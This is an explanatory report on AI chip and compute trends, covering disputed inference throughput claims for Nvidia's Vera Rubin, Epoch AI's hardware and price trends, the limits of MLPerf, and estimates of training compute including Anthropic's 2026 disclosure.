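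Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the data company WEKA and Nebius in which a server with eight B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours. When the cache had to fit in the chips' own memory, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. With extra storage for the cache, the same server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, and the share of requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had an interest in the result.

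Endpoints reports each system's performance at many levels of load, from a few simultaneous requests to more than a thousand. In the Vera Rubin results that Nexithon Technologies quotes, the system produced a total of 804 tokens per second with five simultaneous requests, or 161 for each user, and 90% of first tokens arrived within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it produced a total of 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user, and 90% of first tokens arrived within 9.2 seconds. Total throughput was 61 times as high, but each user received tokens at a fifth of the speed, so a total throughput figure is of little use without the speed per user.

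### Does Vera Rubin deliver ten times the throughput per watt?

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per watt of GB300 on Endpoints, based on a comparison of two runs of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The last two rows of the table are derived from the details Nvidia gives for both runs.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
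| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time within which 90% of first tokens arrived | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |

Throughput per chip rose 28-fold, but each Vera Rubin chip accounts for 2.5 times as much power, so throughput per watt rose about 11-fold. The per-watt figure is the fairer measure for a data centre with a limited power supply.

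GB300 responded slightly faster than Vera Rubin, although Koparkar describes the gain as "at the same response speed". Both runs met a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, but GB300 exceeded it by more, and its users waited half as long for the first token. At exactly 50 tokens per second, GB300 could probably have served a few more users, and about 11% more output would have brought the ratio down to ten. When Nvidia made the claim, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was still provisional.

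The choice of response speed matters more. To reach 50 tokens per second on such a large model, GB300 could handle only one request per chip, while Vera Rubin handled 32. With so few users, GB300 had to read a huge number of parameters for every token it produced. A lower minimum speed would have let it share each read among more users, sharply raising its throughput. The gap would then probably have narrowed towards the factor of about two in v6.1.

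The gain also depends on the model. Endpoints includes two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, alongside the very large one, and Nvidia puts the gain per kilowatt at 5 to 10 times across all three. The tenfold claim therefore applies to fast agents on a very large model and is the top of Nvidia's own range.

A few months earlier, in August, Nvidia reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 in its own tests on recorded coding sessions (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The Endpoints result is about a third of that. The tests differ in their details, so Nvidia's figure may be accurate for the conditions the company chose, but it is a poor estimate of what a typical customer would gain.

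### Why inference can improve faster than FLOP/s

Specification sheets do not predict gains of this size, because FLOP/s matters little when chips are waiting for memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to compare chips more realistically. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much work each chip could do on a fixed set of agent workloads, relative to a GB300.

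By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, Nvidia's main Hopper-generation chip, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its 8-bit FLOP/s is only 2.5 times as high and its memory bandwidth about 2.4 times as high, so neither alone explains the gap.

The number of users who can share each pass over the parameters explains much of this. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and by Epoch AI's figures each 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 31 conversations. Parameters then make up 78% of the data the server reads at each step. At full memory bandwidth, each user would get about 42 tokens per second, and each chip would produce about 160.

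A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of memory. At the same speed for each user, it could serve about 2,950 conversations, and the parameters would make up less than 4% of the data it reads. Each chip would produce about 1,700 tokens per second, more than ten times as many as an H100, with only 2.4 times the bandwidth, because a smaller share of that bandwidth goes to reading parameters. This simple calculation leaves out the reading of prompts and all losses, so it should not be expected to match Epoch AI's factor of 25.

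The number of chips joined by fast links matters for the same reason. On the index, Blackwell Ultra has about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip in a 72-chip rack as in an eight-chip server. The measured difference can be larger. Wing cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a B200 produced 941 tokens per second on DeepSeek-R1 in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

GB300's advantage over the H200 grows with the size of the model. On AgentX, a benchmark of agent workloads, NVIDIA reports that GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The gap is larger on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, while a server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The model therefore has to be split across servers, whose chips exchange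 data over a slower network.

The index is a model of performance and depends on the workloads that Epoch AI chose. Short conversations with a small model would fit easily on an H100, so the advantage of newer chips would be closer to the ratio of their bandwidth or FLOP/s to the H100's. For agents, the difference is large enough to affect estimates of total world capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales data and found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

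## Do chip specifications and prices tell the same story as MLPerf?

Specifications, prices and MLPerf results all show rapid progress, but at different rates. The peak 16-bit speed of AI chips has risen by about 36% a year, while MLPerf record times have often fallen by half or more in a year. Larger clusters account for much of the difference. MLPerf results per chip are closer to the specifications, especially when the comparison includes the move to shorter number formats. Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses, since specification sheets list speeds that real workloads rarely reach, and MLPerf consists of a few short tests in which most entries use Nvidia hardware.

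### Trends in speed, memory and energy

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, compiled mainly from manufacturers' datasheets. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) used an earlier version and found that peak 16-bit speed had grown by 36% a year and 32-bit speed had followed a similar trend. The 16-bit growth rate is slightly slower than the 41% a year Moore's law would give.

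Rahman attributes the growth to more transistors, other advances in manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the number of transistors per chip doubled only every 2.9 years. Clock speeds hardly changed, and the largest chips had reached 858 square millimetres, the largest area that current lithography machines can print in one piece. Part of the gain must therefore have come from designs that do more arithmetic with each transistor.

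The growth rate depends heavily on what counts as speed. The table gives several of Epoch AI's estimates. The memory and energy figures come from its 2023 study of 47 chips.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed without tensor cores or shorter numbers | about 20% | 3.8 years |
| 16-bit speed | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Machine-learning speed per chip since 2015 | about 60% | 1.5 years |
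| Memory capacity | 19% | 4 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 18% | 4.1 years |
| 32-bit operations per joule | 26% | 3 years |

Tensor cores are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. In the 2023 study, chips with tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits, and 13 times as fast at 8 bits, as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so shorter numbers alone would explain only a factor of 2 at 16 bits and 4 at 8 bits. The tensor cores probably account for most of the remaining speedup.

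The industry cannot repeat these gains indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from November 2026, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. If so, speed per chip will probably grow more slowly than the 60% a year it has averaged since 2015.

Each operation also takes less energy than it used to. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that efficiency doubled every two years. At 16-bit precision, the H100 does up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation.

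Other figures suggest slower progress. In its 2026 overview, Epoch AI repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. It also says Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an average gain of 32% a year. A rate of about 30% fits these figures better than 40%. The 2023 study used each chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, and the chip's actual power consumption can differ from that.

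### Why slower growth in memory matters

If arithmetic speeds up more than memory does, each number that a chip reads has to take part in more operations, or the arithmetic circuits will sit idle. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. A simple ratio shows how many operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte:

operations per byte = peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth

Epoch AI lists the H100 at about 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 300 operations per byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip could do 600 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter. A language model needs only about two operations per parameter to write a token, so about 300 users would have to share each pass over the parameters for the chip to reach its peak speed. With a single user, it would run at about 0.3% of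 that peak.

This problem affects training less because the chip processes thousands of tokens together, but the chip still needs enough memory capacity to hold the parameters and intermediate results.

If the trends in the 2023 study continued for ten years, arithmetic speed would rise about 20-fold and memory bandwidth about 5-fold. The ratio between them would rise from the H100's 300 to more than 1,100. Workloads would then gain little from faster arithmetic unless they could reuse each number loaded from memory far more often.

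Memory capacity and bandwidth have grown faster than this in recent chips. Blackwell Ultra, which went on sale about three years after the H100, has about 3.5 times as much memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth, while doubling every four years would have given about 1.7 times. Its peak 8-bit speed is 2.5 times the H100's, so the gap between arithmetic and memory has hardly widened at 8 bits. The gap has widened for 4-bit models. Blackwell Ultra does 4-bit arithmetic about 7.5 times as fast as the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic, but it can read only about 4.8 times as many parameters per second, even though each 4-bit parameter is half as long.

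The industry's total memory bandwidth has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. This is mainly because companies bought many more chips, so the figure is a poor guide to the bandwidth of any single chip.

Links between chips have also improved quickly. Their bandwidth doubled every two years, from 900 gigabytes per second for each H100 to 3.6 terabytes per second for Vera Rubin four years later. Comparisons of peak FLOP/s miss this improvement, which matters a great deal for mixture-of-experts models. This is one reason Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index.

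### How much performance does a dollar buy?

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. At the central rate, the performance that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates the figure for each quarter from sales and prices:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

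The sums cover 24 types of chip, and the prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The method gives the most weight to the chips that buyers spend the most on, so Nvidia's expensive and popular chips dominate the average. A chip that hardly anyone buys has almost no effect on it, even if the chip is excellent.

The rate varied widely. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the closely related H200. Epoch AI models the price of these chips as falling slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then began to roughly double each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The averages below combine the entries for individual chips in Epoch AI's data.

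| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year comes from fitting a single exponential trend to all 12 quarters, which poorly describes a flat period followed by a steep rise. The increase from the first quarter to the last averages 40% a year. Growth had slowed again by the end of 2025, when most buyers had already switched. A forecast that assumes a steady 49% would be risky because the data include only one large change of generation.

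The prices are also hard to compare across companies. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes the designer's profit. Google and Amazon mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but an outside customer would not get such a good deal. If spending shifted from Nvidia to Google, average performance per dollar would rise even if neither company's chips had improved. The prices also cover only the chip or its module, not the rest of the server.

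### Do shorter numbers count as progress?

In this estimate, a chip's performance is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a score of 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second, so the 8-bit mode doesn't raise the H100's score, even though it doubles the number of operations per second.

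Counting bits still gives a chip a higher score at lower precision if its speed rises by a larger factor than its bit width falls. Blackwell Ultra does three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8 bits, so its score is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Standard Blackwell does only twice as many, so its score is the same at both.

Epoch AI rates Blackwell Ultra about a third higher per dollar than standard Blackwell, although the two do the same number of 8-bit operations per clock cycle. The rating therefore probably uses the 4-bit speed. If so, using Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit speed instead would lower the overall growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is more relevant to buyers whose work needs at least 8 bits. Counting bits understates the benefit for buyers who can use 4 bits throughout, because they get more operations for their money.

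Epoch AI's earlier estimates were mostly lower. Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year. The 2023 study found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic on machine-learning chips, or 39% a year, with a wide margin of error. The 2026 overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years across chip generations, or 32% a year.

These estimates differ in method as well as in period. For one series on leading hardware, Epoch AI divided the release price of an eight-GPU server by eight, which spreads the cost of the server and its internal links across the chips. It did not weight the chips by sales. Such a series measures what the best new hardware offers at launch, while the 49% estimate measures what buyers as a group got for their money.

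A much longer comparison happens to match the new estimate. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell Ultra has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, an average gain of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 had no tensor cores, so this figure includes the large gain from introducing them. Without another change of that kind, 30% to 40% a year seems a safer assumption.

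### Peak speed and measured speed

MLPerf can show how much of an increase in peak speed reaches a real workload. For a fixed number of chips:

measured gain = peak gain × new utilisation ÷ old utilisation

Epoch AI puts typical utilisation during machine-learning training at 20% to 70%, depending on the size of the model and how engineers divide it among chips. The table compares peak and measured gains for two changes of chip generation. The Hopper comparison uses the Llama 3.1 405B test, and the Blackwell Ultra figure is Nvidia's best result across several tests.

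| Change of chip | Gain in peak speed | Gain per chip in MLPerf Training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell, before 4-bit training | about 2.5× | about 2.1× |
| Hopper to Blackwell, with 4-bit training on Blackwell | about 5× | 3× |
| Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, at 4 bits | 1.5× | up to 1.6× |

Nvidia reported up to 1,960 trillion FLOP/s per Blackwell chip on the Llama test in v5.0. The chip's 8-bit peak is about 4,950 trillion, so its estimated utilisation was roughly 40%. Hopper was 2.1 times slower but had a peak 2.5 times lower, which implies about 47%. When Nvidia moved to 4-bit training, Blackwell's peak doubled but its measured speed rose by only 42%, and utilisation fell to about 28%.

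Utilisation usually falls when arithmetic becomes faster, because other parts of the work, such as communication and higher-precision calculations, do not speed up with it. DeepSeek-V3 is even harder to run efficiently. In June 2026, Blackwell Ultra reached 1,648 trillion FLOP/s on that model, about a third of its 8-bit peak and 11% of its 4-bit peak.

Unusually, the measured gain from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra slightly exceeded the increase in peak speed, probably because the newer chip has more memory and a higher power limit. The 1.6× gain is a best case, so it does not show that utilisation rose on every test.

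Software is the other main reason for the differences. A chip's rated speed stays the same after launch, but its MLPerf results keep improving as its software does. On the DeepSeek-R1 server test, software improvements cut Blackwell Ultra's cost per token by more than 60% in six months, according to the newsletter writer taekim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The measured gain from a new generation therefore depends on how soon after launch it is tested.

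Over several generations, the two kinds of evidence agree fairly well. Blackwell was 3× as fast as Hopper, Blackwell Ultra was up to 1.6× as fast as Blackwell, and Vera Rubin was typically 1.5× as fast as Blackwell Ultra. Together, these gains make each chip roughly seven times as fast in about four years, or a little over 60% faster each year. Epoch AI's figure for the growth in machine-learning speed per chip is also about 60% a year. The match is approximate, since the three gains come from different tests and one of them is a maximum. Still, it suggests that falling utilisation and better software have roughly cancelled out, and that peak speed has therefore been a reasonable guide to long-run progress in training, as long as it takes lower precision into account.

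### Is MLPerf a representative sample?

Measured results are better evidence than peak speeds only if the tests resemble the work that customers do. Submitters know the models months in advance, so they have time to tune their software for them. SemiAnalysis, which runs a competing inference benchmark, says in *About InferenceX* that companies often submit software "purpose-built for the benchmark itself" whose results do not reflect performance in ordinary use.

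*Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* (2025) makes a similar complaint, based on its authors' long experience with MLPerf. It says that the heavily optimised results from a few chip makers can rarely be reproduced on other models, software versions or hardware configurations without further work. It also notes that MLPerf covers a dozen or fewer combinations of model and task, while the website Hugging Face hosts more than a million models.

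Some of this tuning also helps ordinary users. When Nvidia removed the CPU from the training loop for gpt-oss 20B, it solved a problem that affects mixture-of-experts models generally. Settings chosen for one model at one batch size are less useful elsewhere. AMD's 19-fold software gain on Qwen3.5, achieved outside MLPerf, shows how far ordinary software can initially fall short of a chip's potential. MLPerf results are therefore best read as what a customer could achieve with expert help.

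Tuning also makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and software. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that a result may improve because the chip is better or because the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, recognised a particular pattern in the calculation. MLPerf's reporting rules help, but reproducing a result still requires the same compiler version and system configuration. This weakens any claim about chip progress based on two entries from different rounds.

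The short runs leave out other difficulties. The survey gives the example of a program that gradually slows down as its memory becomes fragmented, which a brief test may not reveal. Short runs are also less likely to include hardware failures. If a cluster had one failure a day on average, a seven-minute benchmark run would have about a 0.5% chance of being interrupted, but a real training run of 26 days would have to recover from about 26 failures. Two systems with the same MLPerf time could therefore differ considerably in how long they take to train a real model.

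Energy use is missing from many results. According to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025), MLPerf's logs can include power measurements, and some training entries have included them since v2.0. Without such data, a slower chip can look worse than it is. In KRAI's comparison, the slower GH200 drew so much less power than the H200 that it used about 2% to 5% less energy for the same training task. According to the hardware survey, fair comparisons between GPUs and more specialised chips need power measurements for the whole system, taken at the wall socket.

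### Who takes part

Most MLPerf entries use Nvidia chips. Nvidia says that 80% of closed-division entries in Training v6.1 ran on its platforms, and that only its hardware had results on all seven tests. Many of these entries came from its partners, such as server makers and cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and just over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia is therefore overrepresented in MLPerf relative to its share of the hardware in use, and MLPerf trends largely reflect changes in Nvidia's products.

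Google, a founding member of MLCommons, has participated irregularly in MLPerf. It submitted its Trillium TPU to Inference v5.0, released in April 2025, but taekim notes that it entered no TPU in v5.1 or v6.0. All the accelerators in v6.0 came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, so that round has no results for the chips that Google, Amazon and Huawei use on a large scale. Google returned with TPU results in Training v6.1.

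A company's absence from a test is hard to interpret, because it may expect to lose, have no outside customers to impress, or have more urgent engineering work. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test in Inference v6.0, but it told taekim that it planned to submit results later, and it led the test in the next round. If companies tend to enter once their software is ready, published results will look better than what the hardware could typically do at the time. This should affect comparisons between companies more than the long-run trend for one company that enters every round.

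### How well do the defences hold up?

MLCommons defends the suite as open-source and peer-reviewed, and says it gives competitors "a level playing field", according to insideHPC. Unlike specification sheets, MLPerf's tests cover whole systems, including the software and the network. Shadi Saba of CoreWeave told taekim that outsiders can verify and reproduce the results. MLCommons also corrects results after publishing them.

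These defenses are good answers to a charge of cheating, since competitors inspect the code and systems in the Available category must run generally supported software. They are less convincing on tuning. The defenders and the critics may both be right, because a result can be fully reproducible on the same model and machine and still poorly predict performance on a different model.

The criticism that MLPerf is out of date has become weaker. *Framing AI System Benchmarking as a Learning Task* said in 2025 that MLPerf's language tests still emphasised BERT, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In Inference v6.0, five of the eleven tests were new or updated, which a co-chair of the working group called the most significant revision so far. But a suite with fixed rounds will always lag behind a field in which important models appear every few weeks.

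SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this delay by repeating its InferenceX tests whenever the software or another part of the configuration changes. It publishes the instructions and log for each run, and estimates of the energy and cost per token. A valid run of its agent test must last at least 15 minutes. The benchmark covers chips from Nvidia and AMD and Google's seventh-generation TPU. Bill Jia, a Google vice-president, welcomes the benchmark in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters*, so Google's absence from MLPerf Inference does not mean it avoids every public comparison.

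Chip makers can tune for InferenceX's public workloads too, and Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the open-source tool that generates the requests in the benchmark's agent test. InferenceX does not measure training, so it cannot replace MLPerf Training as a check on manufacturers' claims.

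## How fast have the computing demands of real AI models grown?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while speed per chip has grown by roughly 60% a year. The fivefold rate is an average over six years, and the highest known figure has risen more slowly since mid-2025. The rate also depends on outside estimates, because most leading developers keep their figures secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. Demand for inference is harder to measure, but it appears to have grown faster than training compute, based on the few available figures.

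### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute behind leading AI models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A doubling time converts to a yearly rate as follows:

yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

A doubling every 3.4 months is growth of about 11.5× a year. But Amodei and Hernandez based that estimate on only about 15 models. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used more than 120 and found a doubling time closer to six months, or 4× a year.

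The two rates diverge quickly. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the largest model's training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model in September 2026 would have taken about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 1,700 times the highest current estimate for any real model.

The choice of models explains part of the early error. The 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and used most of its compute to simulate games. When Epoch AI updated the trend in 2024, it left out AlphaGo Zero and a sister program because they distorted the whole curve. The 2018 series also ended about when growth among the largest models slowed. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early researchers had been using far less hardware than they could have, so they could scale up quickly at first but needed large dedicated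 clusters beyond about 10²² FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but doubling every six months for 12 years gives a factor of only about 17 million. The larger number probably compares a small model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

The growth rate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues treated the large corporate systems that appeared from about 2015 as a separate group, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models of the same year. Compute in this group doubled only every 10 months, or 2.3× a year. In 2024, Epoch AI switched to a simpler definition, counting a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. By this definition, frontier compute grew 5.3× a year, more than twice the earlier figure. The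 table gives the main estimates.

| Estimate | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | About 15 leading models | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | More than 120 milestone models | 2010–2022 | about 4× | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| | Ten largest at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
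| | Ten largest at release, without the Go programs | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| | Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | Notable models | since 2010 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

A notable model is one that set a new state of the art, attracted many citations, had historical importance or had many users. The computing demands of language models grew 9.5× a year because these models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. Growth then slowed to about the same rate as for other models. The other rates in the table, except the 2018 estimate, lie between 4× and 5.3×, which is close agreement for data of this quality. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× for its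 current frontier rate.

### How researchers estimate training compute

Researchers mostly use two methods to estimate training compute. The first counts operations with a rule of thumb, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which gave 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. It works only if the developer has published both the parameter count and the token count.

The second method starts from the hardware:

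training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

DeepSeek published enough to test one method against the other. Its 2.788 million H800 chip-hours come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, about 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so at full utilisation the chips would have done about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation usually falls between 20% and 70%, which alone would give an estimate of 2 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure is within that range, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33% utilisation.

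But DeepSeek did much of its training at 8 bits, and the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high. An analyst who used that peak with the same range of utilisation would get 4 × 10²⁴ to 14 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high even at the bottom of the range. The hardware method can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more when the analyst has to guess the precision and the utilisation. Sevilla and colleagues often assumed a utilisation of 10%, and sometimes had to guess the type of chip from the year of publication.

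Both methods usually cover only the final training run. Developers also use a lot of compute for experiments and failed attempts, but rarely report how much. The total compute used for research could therefore grow faster or slower than the published trend.

### The largest known training runs

The highest estimate of training compute at the end of 2026 is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, lists it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is roughly 280 times the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and 25 times that for Llama 3.1 405B, the two largest models that MLPerf has used for training tests.

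The next table lists some of the largest models since 2020, with Epoch AI's estimates for each. The last column gives the yearly growth rate since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Yearly growth since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.5× |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4× |
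| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7× |

In 2024, Epoch AI checked its trend by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3 at 4× to 5× a year. The projection gave 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra's, and the estimated compute of both models fell within those ranges. The same projection gives 2 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for September 2026. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, that model used less than half of the lower figure.

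From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, computing demands grew about 3.6× a year on average. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year, which is based on the five largest language models. Most of those in early 2020 were much smaller than GPT-3, so Epoch AI's trend starts from a lower point. A trend fitted to six years of data also responds slowly to a change in the last year.

The slowdown since Grok 4 is worth watching, but it depends on just two estimates, and an unreported model may have used more compute than GPT-6 Astra. For planning, assuming growth of about 3× to 5× a year seems safer than assuming 5× alone.

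### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026. Its chief science officer published an article about ways to measure AI progress, Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish commented on training compute the same day. According to a Chinese report on both, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took far less, and people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

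According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure covers a single model, including the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. It excludes the experiments that led up to the model and the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic still needs a great deal of hardware for those purposes, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year.

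Anthropic had said something similar once before, in early 2025. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, as Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. It added that future models would be much bigger. Those models may well have been much bigger, but in 2026 most were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The statement is about "most" models, counting small and large ones equally, so it could be true even if the largest Claude models all exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded that threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 stayed below it, and possibly Opus 5.0. These are one outsider's inferences, and Anthropic has not published a figure for any of these models.

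Nesov's own earlier estimate is a good example of how outsiders can go wrong. Without the number of parameters or chips, he worked partly from the prices Anthropic charges and the profit it might make on each token. He had assumed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each one. After the disclosure, he reduced these to 450 billion and 60. The rule of thumb gives:

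before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate fell by a factor of four, although the assumed model size fell by only a third. Such estimates are very sensitive to model size because larger models usually train on more text, so compute rises with roughly the square of the size.

### Does the disclosure change the trend?

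The disclosure does not directly lower the record, because no Claude model was near the top of the list. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But several of those figures are also outside estimates, and errors in the latest ones matter more than errors in the early ones. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, so the starting figure is fairly reliable. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were four times too high, the average growth since GPT-3 would fall from 3.6× to 2.9× a year, which is still far faster than the growth in speed per chip.

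Analysts may have overestimated some companies' training compute more than others'. McCandlish says that Anthropic does not know its competitors' training data but believes that it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, analysts who assumed ordinary efficiency would have overestimated Claude's training compute in particular. Kaplan attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, so the models that use the most compute are not necessarily the most capable.

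The amount of missing data is a bigger problem. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. If companies hide their largest runs, growth is faster than it looks, but if they hide efficient models, as Anthropic mostly did, the published estimates overstate how much compute a leading model typically needs. Trends up to about 2023 are therefore much better supported than any claim about the past year.

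### Why the 10²⁶ line matters

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a threshold for identifying frontier models, whose developers have safety obligations. A capable model trained with less compute could fall outside these rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

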